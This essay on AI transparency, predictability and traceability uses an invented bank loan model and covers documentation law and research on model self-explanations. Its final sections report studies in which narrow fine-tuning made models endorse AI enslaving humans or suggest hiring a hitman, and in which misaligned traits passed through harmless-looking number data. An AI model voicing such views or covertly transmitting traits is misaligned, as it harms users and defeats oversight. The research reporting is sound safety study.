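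The human-factors researchers have a better answer, which is that an operator doesn't need to be able to work out the next move unaided. Deep Blue could display that move and its estimated chance of winning. In Chen and colleagues' model, this kind of information about the future makes an interface transparent. The future can remain uncertain, because the model's third level includes uncertainty. Chen and colleagues also stress that transparency shouldn't always increase trust. If a system is unreliable, a transparent interface should make people trust it less.

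So an unmanned vehicle whose display correctly shows a chance of success of about 50% can be transparent in Chen and colleagues' sense, but not under the Jyväskylä definition, which requires the behaviour itself to be predictable. Endsley's phrase "predictability of the system" could mean either, although the National Academies' version includes uncertainty and is closer to Chen and colleagues'.

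Chen and colleagues' reading is the better basis for a definition of transparency. If predictable behaviour counted towards transparency, the bank could make its system more transparent by refusing everyone. Anyone who noticed the pattern could then predict every decision, even though the bank had disclosed nothing. A requirement to provide good forecasts and admit their uncertainty doesn't have this problem. The bank could meet it with a system that is hard to predict, as long as it admitted the difficulty.

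If transparency does not require predictable behaviour, the bank could be transparent by disclosing everything, including that nobody knows what its network will do, and applicants would still be unable to plan. This is a serious fault, but it seems clearer to call the system unpredictable than to say it lacks transparency. The remedy is also different, because the bank would have to change the network and not just what it tells people.

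### Two loan models that are wrong equally often

Even if predictability is not part of transparency, it could be one of its effects. To find out, researchers need a way to measure predictability.

Suppose the bank tests two models on 1,000 past applicants, and each gets 200 wrong. Model A is wrong about exactly the 200 applicants with short credit records, while Model B's errors fall at random. Both models are wrong 20% of the time, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy alone.

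The Brier score measures how well an observer predicts when a model will be wrong. Before seeing each result, the observer states the probability *q* that the model will be wrong. Afterwards, *v* is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *v*)² over all cases, so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

An observer who knows Model A's weakness gives a probability of 1 for applicants with short records and 0 for everyone else. Every forecast is exactly right, so the Brier score is 0.

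For Model B, the best possible forecast is 0.2 for everyone. In the 20% of cases where the model is wrong, the squared difference is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and in the other 80% it is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The Brier score is therefore:

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

Any other fixed forecast does worse. An observer who always forecast 0.5 would score 0.25, and one who was sure the model was never wrong would score 0.2.

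An observer who knows only Model A's overall error rate would also assign everyone a 0.2 chance of error and score 0.16. If the bank told this observer about the short records, the score would fall to 0. No disclosure could do the same for Model B, because its errors have no pattern. Transparency can remove uncertainty caused by an observer's ignorance, but not by chance.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes this dependence on the observer in its general definition of a system's unpredictability, which is the lowest average error that any predictor from a given family can achieve. Limits on data, computing power or other resources determine the family. For Model A, a predictor that uses the length of credit records can reach an error of 0. If income were unrelated to who had a short record, a predictor that could use only income could not get below 0.16.

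The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger could easily learn when to take the wheel. Both factors affect the performance of two more. The last two seem to follow no simple pattern, and the paper argues that they are worse cars for that reason, other things being equal.

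The same is true of the loan models. If the pattern continued, the bank could send the 200 applicants with short records to an employee, and Model A would make no errors on the other 800. The bank would expect about 160 errors if Model B decided any 800 applicants. But a predictable system can still be unfair. Without the employee, all of Model A's errors would fall on people with short records, many of them young or new to the country.

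These scores measure forecasts of a model's errors, not of its decisions. An observer may know that Model A will be wrong about someone with a short record and still not know whether it will approve them, because which decision is wrong depends on whether that person would have repaid. If a system refused everyone, its decisions would be obvious in advance, but its errors would be as hard to forecast as repayment itself. The bank's risk managers may care more about the errors, while applicants mostly want to know the decision.

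### What people predicted after seeing inside a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps people predict its outputs. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that predicted each apartment's price from either two facts or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded price for every apartment shown, so only the presentation differed. After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, the groups with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave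 their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, which fits the view that predictability is an effect of transparency. But they didn't follow the model more closely than the others did, even though its estimates were more accurate than their own.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these mistakes. A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. In a third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights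 essentially disappeared. The weights had probably distracted people from noticing that an apartment was unusual.

When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reanalyzed their first two experiments, they found that people who saw all eight of a model's weights were the worst of any group at guessing its predictions. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. If it is right, showing people the weights made the model's predictions easier to guess when there were two weights and harder when there were eight.

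Transparency can therefore improve predictability, but not automatically. The experiments also show that correct predictions aren't enough, because an operator might foresee a model's exact output for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom and still not notice that the output is absurd.

### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Nobody can calculate a large language model's output by hand, but the model can explain its answer in ordinary language. *Self-CTRL* (2026) judges such explanations by whether they help an outsider predict what the model will do with related inputs. One of its examples is an explanation that the model refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, since it would block some history questions and let through many dangerous requests. But if the explanation were accurate, it would be very useful, because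 anyone could use it to find both kinds of mistake.

Here predictability serves as a sign of transparency. If people make better forecasts after reading an explanation, it probably contained true information about the model. Correct forecasts alone are weaker evidence, because people might have made them without the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, a 2024 paper, points out that it is hard to ensure people rely on the explanation and not on their general knowledge. For example, people who know that Paris is in France can predict a good model's answer to that question without reading an explanation.

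*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by testing in two phases. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. The predictor then tries again with the model's explanation of its original answer. Any improvement between the phases measures what the explanation added.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this kind of test with people and language models as predictors. They used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, and changed them in several ways. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants had to predict the model's answer, whether or not they agreed with it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which are old by now, and the human participants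 made predictions only about GPT-4.

Explanations helped both people and models predict the answers. The weaker of the two predictor models improved by about 0.30 on average when it saw reasoning written before the answer, and by about 0.32 when it saw an explanation written afterwards. A gain of 1 would mean going from no correct predictions to all correct. The stronger predictor gained only about 0.15 and 0.16, mainly because it was already better without explanations. On questions with added background facts, for instance, it started at 0.627 and the weaker one at 0.405.

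The lower figure is worse than tossing a coin. The predictor models first had to decide whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so some of the improvement may have come from guessing more often rather than more accurately. The size of the gain also depended heavily on how Hong and Roth changed the questions, so an explanation that seems informative in one test might add little in another.

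Other results disagree even about whether explanations help with prediction. According to the 2024 paper on faithfulness, a 2023 study led by a different Chen found that people considered models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations improved prediction for every model it tested. It also concludes that the explanations contained information about the model that an outside observer could not otherwise get.

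*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit when it tested two models from the Qwen family. Five predictor models of very different strengths did no better with the explanations than with the conversation transcript alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. They made confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and many were wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from the positive ones because the tasks were different.

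A bad explanation may reduce a strong predictor's accuracy more than a weak one's, because the strong predictor starts with better forecasts. Suppose the bank's most experienced loan officers predict 85% of the network's decisions correctly without its explanations, but only 78% after reading them. The explanations would make the network less predictable to these officers, even if new staff found them helpful. The bank would notice this only if it tested the two groups separately, with and without the explanations.

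## Whether transparency covers the whole development lifecycle

Explanations and forecasts concern a system that already exists, but the regulator in the bank example also asks about the managers' earlier choice of the neural network over the scorecard. If transparency covers the whole lifecycle, the bank must be able to account for that choice before it can call its system transparent. If transparency applies only to the system, the choice may still matter, but not for transparency.

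### From design decisions to deployment

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues for very broad records. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Explaining behaviour is a demanding requirement. If the network makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants, a file that named the training dataset wouldn't explain why, but a note that the dataset contained very few self-employed borrowers might. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also extends traceability beyond the running system, to development and testing, users' behaviour and auditing.

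*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's risk management framework, gives transparency itself a similar scope. It defines transparency by how much information people can get about an AI system they interact with and about what it produces. That information ranges from design decisions and training data to deployment decisions, including when they were made "and by whom". NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

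The current text isn't entirely consistent. It also says that transparency can answer what happened in the system, while explainability covers how the system made a decision and interpretability covers why it made that decision. The question of why managers bought the network fits none of these, although it clearly falls within the scope NIST gives to transparency.

David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* divides transparency into process and outcome transparency. Process transparency requires a team to show that it designed and deployed the system ethically, fairly and safely from start to finish. Outcome transparency requires the team to justify a particular result and explain it in terms the affected person can understand. The bank could give a refused applicant a true and clear reason but still lack process transparency if nobody had compared the network's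 errors across groups before launch. It could also follow and fully document a careful process but be unable to explain the refusal.

Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, treat transparency as a broad concept that covers the whole lifecycle and is achieved through traceability, documentation, record-keeping, explainability and several other measures. They looked at ten EU laws that impose transparency requirements, in areas from financial markets to working conditions, and found that none defined the term. The duties in these laws included preserving and storing information inside an organisation as well as giving it to outsiders. This is some evidence that EU law used the word broadly before AI came along, though Kiseleva and colleagues say that their selection of laws was not comprehensive.

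They also sort transparency by who receives the information. In healthcare, developers owe "insider" transparency to themselves and "internal" transparency to doctors, while patients receive "external" transparency. At the bank, the corresponding groups would be the supplier's engineers, the bank's staff and the applicants. An engineer who inherits a colleague's undocumented model would probably see why developers need transparency among themselves.

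### Keeping the word for the system

In the narrow view, transparency concerns the system and what people need to know to use it, while records of how people built it belong to accountability or quality management. The OECD took this approach when it moved traceability to its accountability principle. Kroll (2020) comes close to this view in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, writing that transparency helps in governing computer systems "only insofar as it serves accountability". Kroll and Kiseleva's team want many of the same records, but Kiseleva and colleagues treat traceability as a means to transparency, while Kroll uses traceability to work out when transparency is worth having.

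Traceability is easy to confuse with related terms such as transparency and accountability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as linking a system's behaviour to design choices, data use and responsible parties, and says that NIST names it as a core characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST's list does not include traceability, and the closest entry is "accountable and transparent".

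The EU's AI Act supports both views. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, Article 13 covers transparency, while separate articles cover technical documentation, logs and quality management. Kiseleva and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for this separation. For general-purpose models, however, *Recital 101* in the European Commission's edition lists drawing up documentation among the "transparency measures" that providers must take. The transparency chapter of a code of practice published by the European Commission (2025) also deals with documentation duties. A supplier's record of its design decisions is therefore a transparency measure for a language model but comes under a different heading for a credit-scoring system.

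One argument for the narrow view is that two identical systems should be equally transparent. Suppose two banks buy the same network, but only one records its reasons for buying it. Anyone inspecting the two networks would learn the same things from each, so it would be strange to call one more opaque because its buyer kept no records.

This is a good reason not to count the bank's minutes as a property of the network, but they are still relevant to transparency because the first bank's *decision* is more transparent than the second's. The Jyväskylä framework handles this well by having separate conditions for the system and its development.

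The choice of definition also affects when a transparency duty begins. A bank can add an explanation tool to a finished system, but it can't reconstruct a meeting that nobody recorded, so a duty covering the lifecycle has to begin before the system exists. Such a duty has to cover the bank as well as the supplier, because the supplier knows most about how the network works but only the bank knows why it bought it. A broad duty can also apply where no system exists. If the bank abandoned a model after finding that it discriminated against older applicants, customers might reasonably want to know whether the loan officers had been discriminating in the same way.

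### A one-page record for the loan model

A useful record of the bank's choice could be short. This example is invented, and a real record would give people's names as well as their job titles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Score applications for personal loans |
| Options considered | Loan officers alone; in-house scorecard; supplier's network, version 2.3 |
| Why not loan officers alone | Applicants waited nine days on average |
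| Why not the scorecard | Right about 91.0% of test loans, against 91.6% for the network |
| Objection | Head of data: the gain is too small to justify losing readable reasons |
| Decision | Credit committee, 12 March 2026; head of lending proposed, chief risk officer approved |
| Test data | 8,000 loans made in 2025, with repayments up to the end of February 2026; no refused applicants |
| Results for employees (7,200 loans) | Scorecard 91.3%, network 92.4% |
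| Results for the self-employed (800 loans) | Scorecard 88.0%, network 84.0% |
| Known failures | For 3% of test applicants, a higher income lowered the network's score |
| Not tested | Higher interest rates |
| Next review | March 2027, or sooner if interest rates rise by one percentage point |

Here a model is right about a loan if it would have approved a borrower who kept up the repayments or refused one who didn't.

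The entries on technology choice let the regulator judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth it. A gain of 0.6 percentage points on 8,000 loans means the network got 48 more of them right than the scorecard did. The entries omit how often the two models disagreed. If they disagreed on 400 loans, and the network got 224 of these right and the scorecard 176, a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 9 to 87 loans. The network would then probably be more accurate, but perhaps by as little as 0.1 percentage points.

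The choice looks worse when the results are split by group. The network was right about 80 more employees than the scorecard was, but wrong about 32 more self-employed people. The committee accepted more mistakes about one group in exchange for fewer about the other, whether or not anyone described it that way.

The description of the test data reveals two more problems that a reader couldn't find from the network's "91.6% accurate" figure alone. Borrowers who took out loans in December 2025 had only about two months to default before the test, so some who counted as good will default later. The test also leaves out everyone the bank refused in 2025. Nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so the test can't show how either model would do with people the bank used to turn away.

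### What the log can't answer

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records *from* a system, such as logs of what it did, from records *about* it, such as how people commissioned, built and tested it. The table above is a record about the network. A log entry from the network might look like this:

4 June 2026, 10:32:07; application 48213; version 2.3; score 388; cut-off 400; refused

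An investigator needs both kinds of record, because they answer different questions.

| Question | Output log | Development record |
|---|---|---|
| Which version refused this applicant? | 2.3 | No answer |
| How many applicants did the network refuse in June? | The investigator can count them | No answer |
| Did the bank have a more readable alternative? | No answer | Yes, the scorecard |
| Who accepted the loss of readability? | No answer | The credit committee, over an objection |
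| Did the bank know that the network was worse for the self-employed? | No answer | Yes, before launch |
| Does the test apply if interest rates rise? | No answer | The bank never checked |

Keeping a longer log wouldn't help with the last four questions. Even if the bank saved every calculation the network made, an investigator wouldn't find the scorecard among them.

The record covers the bank's decisions but not the supplier's, so it can't show why the network does badly with self-employed people. It also can't settle whether the committee chose well. Regulators might disagree about whether a small gain in accuracy was a good enough reason, but the record would at least let them argue about the bank's actual reasons.

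### Logs, design choices and dates in the law

The AI Act deals with these two kinds of record separately. *Article 12* in the European Commission's edition requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, to provide "traceability of the functioning" of the system, but it doesn't mention design decisions. The article sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For credit scoring, the provider has to work out which events are relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system.

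*Annex IV* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare. The file must explain the key design choices, including their rationale and assumptions, and state what the system optimises for. It must also describe the origin of the training data, the testing procedures and the expected accuracy for particular groups. The "responsible persons" must date and sign the test reports. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare the file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date.

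*Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has a shorter list for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Every provider it covers must document its design choices, the reasons for them, and the data used for testing. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must document their evaluation results. If a bank built its loan system on a smaller language model, that model's developers could document why they chose a training method without documenting how well the model performed.

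In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Design choices | Evaluation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Not covered | Not covered | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
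| Annex IV | Yes, with reasons | Yes, including accuracy by group | Same dates as Article 12 |
| Annex XI, all covered models | Yes, with reasons | Test data but not results | 2 August 2025 |
| Annex XI, systemic-risk models | Yes, with reasons | Yes, including results | 2 August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary; published in December 2023 |

The high-risk rules may never apply to the bank's network. Under the Omnibus, a system already on the market before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. The supplier could therefore sell version 2.3 until late 2027 and never have to complete an Annex IV file for it, provided it made no significant design changes afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining the network on new loans would count as a significant change.

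Annex IV also requires the provider to give the reasons behind a design, but doesn't expressly require it to say which alternatives it rejected. It does require "decisions about any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions used to comply with the Act. Since the Act sets requirements for both accuracy and transparency, a provider that gave up readable scores for better accuracy should arguably record this. But that record would only explain the provider's decision to build a network. Annex IV doesn't require the bank, as a buyer, to explain why it turned down the scorecard. Article 27 requires banks that use credit-scoring systems to assess the risks to people's rights, but that assessment doesn't have to compare the system with a simpler one.

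NIST's voluntary guidance comes closer. It says everyone involved shares responsibility for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool. NIST's companion playbook advises organisations to document how they selected their metrics and which others they considered. Applying the same advice to models would produce the second, third and fourth rows of the bank's record.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has controls for documenting a system's design and development, testing it and recording event logs. A separate group of controls covers information for users and other interested parties. The standard separates keeping a record from showing it to someone, much as the narrow view does. Organisations can leave out controls if they justify doing so, so an applicant can't tell from a certificate alone whether the bank recorded its choice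 of model.

### Cost, secrecy and blame

Companies have some good reasons to dislike broad records, most obviously cost. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on one company's large system, calls traceability resource-intensive. Teams had developed the system's components with different tools and processes, and some components may have had extensive traces that nobody maintained after the company adopted methods with less documentation. Staff relied on workarounds instead. The system's complexity seems to have prevented the traceability that would have made it easier to manage. *Why don't we trace?* (Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, 2023), a study of the barriers to software traceability, repeats a description of it as "sought-after, yet often elusive".

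But much of that cost comes from linking many small items to each other and repairing the links whenever the software changes. The bank's record has twelve rows, most of which describe work that staff had already done. Splitting the test results by group might take an afternoon. Testing the network at higher interest rates would take much more work, but the bank can easily record that nobody did it. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies submit their Annex IV information on a simplified form.

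Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit access to records than to avoid keeping them. NIST says that transparency measures should take account of the need to protect proprietary information. The AI Act does this partly by intending the Annex IV file for authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, rather than for the public. The Omnibus lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain such documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality regulator could then see the results for self-employed applicants without competitors seeing them. The applicants wouldn't see the results either, so they would have to trust that an authority was checking them.

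Security raises a similar problem, especially for the list of known failures. If the bank published the exact incomes at which a higher figure lowers the score, some applicants would understate their earnings. The bank could publish that the problem affects 3% of applicants and keep the thresholds private, but it should share them with its loan officers, who need to know which refusals to question. The Omnibus has a similar rule for when one company takes over legal responsibility for a system from another, for example by modifying it substantially. The original provider must tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

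People may also object because they fear the company will blame them. A rule that every decision must be traceable to an individual developer could make a junior engineer responsible for a problem that managers created by cutting the testing budget. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One said employees "became depressed and less focused". But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. The researchers recruited participants online and relied on what they reported, so these figures are better evidence that resistance happens than of how common it is.

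A record can spread blame more fairly if it shows who had authority and who objected, as well as listing names. The bank's record shows that the head of data objected and the chief risk officer approved. Without that record, a later inquiry might well blame the head of data, whose team ran the tests. The record could also show who set the deadline and the budget, although the Jyväskylä condition, which is about individual developers, doesn't require this.

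The hardest problem is that people can write a record afterwards to make a decision look better. Signed and dated test reports and version-control systems that keep earlier versions of a file make this harder but not impossible. One participant in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues described people making mass changes to information to meet performance targets, then changing it back once the audit was over.

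Dates also can't prove that a reason is sincere. The committee might write "accuracy" on the day of the meeting even if the real reason was a discount from the supplier. An investigator can check the stated reason against documents the committee didn't write. If the supplier's contract is dated 2 March and the accuracy test finished on 9 March, accuracy can't have been the reason for signing. This check works only if the record gives specific reasons and dates, which is a good reason to prefer the twelve rows to a paragraph about the bank's commitment to responsible AI.

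### When an AI agent made the change

Tracing a decision to a developer has become harder now that AI agents write much of the code. Suppose an engineer at the supplier told an agent to "clean up the loan data before training". The agent found that 6,000 of the 90,000 loan records had no employer's name, treated them as incomplete and wrote code to delete them. Many of those borrowers had left that field blank because they were self-employed. The code ran without errors, and a colleague approved it along with 30 other changes that day. This would explain why the network does badly with self-employed applicants, even though nobody at the supplier decided to remove self-employed borrowers from the data.

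If the agent worked through the engineer's account, the version history would list the engineer as the author. The record would satisfy a literal reading of the Jyväskylä condition but mislead readers about who made which decisions.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, cites a NIST rule that people should be able to trace a security-relevant action to the entity "on whose behalf the action is being taken". For the deletion, that would be the engineer or the supplier. The rule is a sensible way to decide who has to answer for the change, but it doesn't explain why the agent made it.

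The same paper quotes a technical definition under which traceability is the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". The code that deleted the records has a reason of sorts, since someone asked for clean data, but that may not have been a good reason to delete these particular records. *From Traceability to Justifiability* argues that the standard definitions already point towards justification, but that the traced record contains no assessment of whether the justification holds. The approval in the supplier's files proves only that a colleague approved the change, and that colleague had 31 changes to review in a seven-hour day, which left less than 14 minutes for each.

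More detailed logs would help. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that can retrieve files and use other software, says that tracing an agent's action means reconstructing its inputs, intermediate decisions, use of memory and calls to tools. With that information, an investigator at the supplier could find the step at which the agent classified the records as incomplete. The investigator should rely more on what the agent did than on its written reasons, since models' accounts of themselves can be wrong.

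The condition about individual developers could then become three more useful questions: who gave the instruction, what did the agent do with it, and what did the person who accepted the result check? Here the engineer gave a vague instruction, the agent chose to delete the records, and the reviewer checked that the code ran. The supplier could fix all three problems. It could also ask why it expects one person to review 31 changes a day, a question it would probably miss if it were looking for the guilty developer.

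Even this wouldn't ensure that anyone understood the result. A participant interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* warned of a "loss of architectural visibility" as AI-generated components accumulate, and of code that appears to work but that nobody can validate or maintain. The paper treats traceability and comprehensibility as one dimension, because both depend on an organisation knowing what its system does and being able to explain it. With agents, an organisation can easily have one without the other. The supplier might be able to trace every line of its data-cleaning program to an instruction and a reviewer, yet employ nobody who could tell the bank what the program does to a self-employed applicant's record.

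## How far a complete record makes behaviour predictable

The Jyväskylä definition requires both traceability and predictability, which would make most sense if traceability led to predictability. It does for the bank's scorecard, because anyone who reads the formula can work out the next decision. The link is less certain for large language models, since researchers have trained them on examples they knew in full and still been surprised by how the models behaved.

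Suppose the bank adds a language model to its website to answer applicants' questions, and keeps every record about this assistant that it can.

### One question and 80 answers

The assistant's most predictable behaviour should be giving the same answer when asked the same question twice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Engineers can switch off this randomness by setting a number called the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. The same question should then get the same answer every time.

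In practice, a complete record often doesn't make behaviour predictable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, where 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

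The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

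The order of the additions changes because a server handles several people's requests in one batch. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that the many processors in a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the cause here, since the same multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

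The bank's log could therefore contain the question, the model version and the temperature, but not the number of other people using the server, which made the two answers differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the answers, especially in models that write out their reasoning, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of argument.

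Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the fastest version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the approach.

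The fix would let an investigator at the bank reproduce a disputed conversation, but it helps less with forecasting the model's answers. The 1,000 identical answers were predictable only to someone who had already seen one of them. If an applicant words a question slightly differently, the model receives a new input, and the bank has no record of the model's answer to it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

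Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a case where researchers knew exactly what they had added to a model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer was code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

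The team also asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They chose the eight questions, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

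According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a pre-publication survey of experts showed that the result was highly unexpected.

Inspecting the code alone wouldn't have been enough to predict the misalignment. One control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The resulting model didn't show similar misalignment, and neither did models trained on secure code or models trained to comply with harmful requests. A record that listed every line of code but left out the requests would make the harmful training set and the harmless one look the same.

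Nobody outside OpenAI had the full record for GPT-4o, since the company hasn't published the model's original training data. But the effect also appears in Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which does publish its training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced it there with insecure code and with bad medical advice.

Other training sets have similar effects. Betley and colleagues cite work in which risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. A reviewer at the bank's supplier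 would probably have approved a file of popular chemistry answers.

### Predicting where the misalignment appears

Researchers have since proposed several explanations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts them into three groups: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" the model had already learned, the model picks up the intent the examples imply, or the cause lies in the training process. It says the question remains open.

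Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation and argue that the effect is predictable. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model on these prompts and on the training prompts, and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates internally. They used these to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, where −1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. For models without the fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

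This result probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from a model's earlier activations, and could explain 20% to 50% of the variation.

The distance measure also predicts only where misalignment will appear, not whether it will. Betley's team trained some models on insecure code and others on a parallel dataset of secure code. The two datasets had similar prompts, so their distances from any test prompt should also be similar, but only the insecure code made the models broadly misaligned. Anyone using the measure would already have to know that a training set was dangerous.

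The form of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested a proposed remedy, which is to find the pattern of activations associated with misalignment and remove it. When they found the pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became even more misaligned.

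The forecasts in both papers came from running the model before fine-tuning, and a written description of the data could not replace that step. If the bank's supplier wants to know how a new batch of training examples will affect the assistant, it should keep a working copy of the earlier version as well as the written records. It should also keep the details of its tests, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

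### Traits passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could see that something was wrong with most of the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where even that isn't possible. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't purely numerical and used 10,000 of the remaining examples to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction caused no comparable shift.

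The team calls this subliminal learning. It can also pass on misalignment. When the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code, its student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students that learned from the teacher's correct and harmless-looking solutions to school maths problems also gave misaligned answers, about 8% of the time.

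Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading the most common outputs, having a language model classify the data, and giving a model the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. None of these methods reliably found any.

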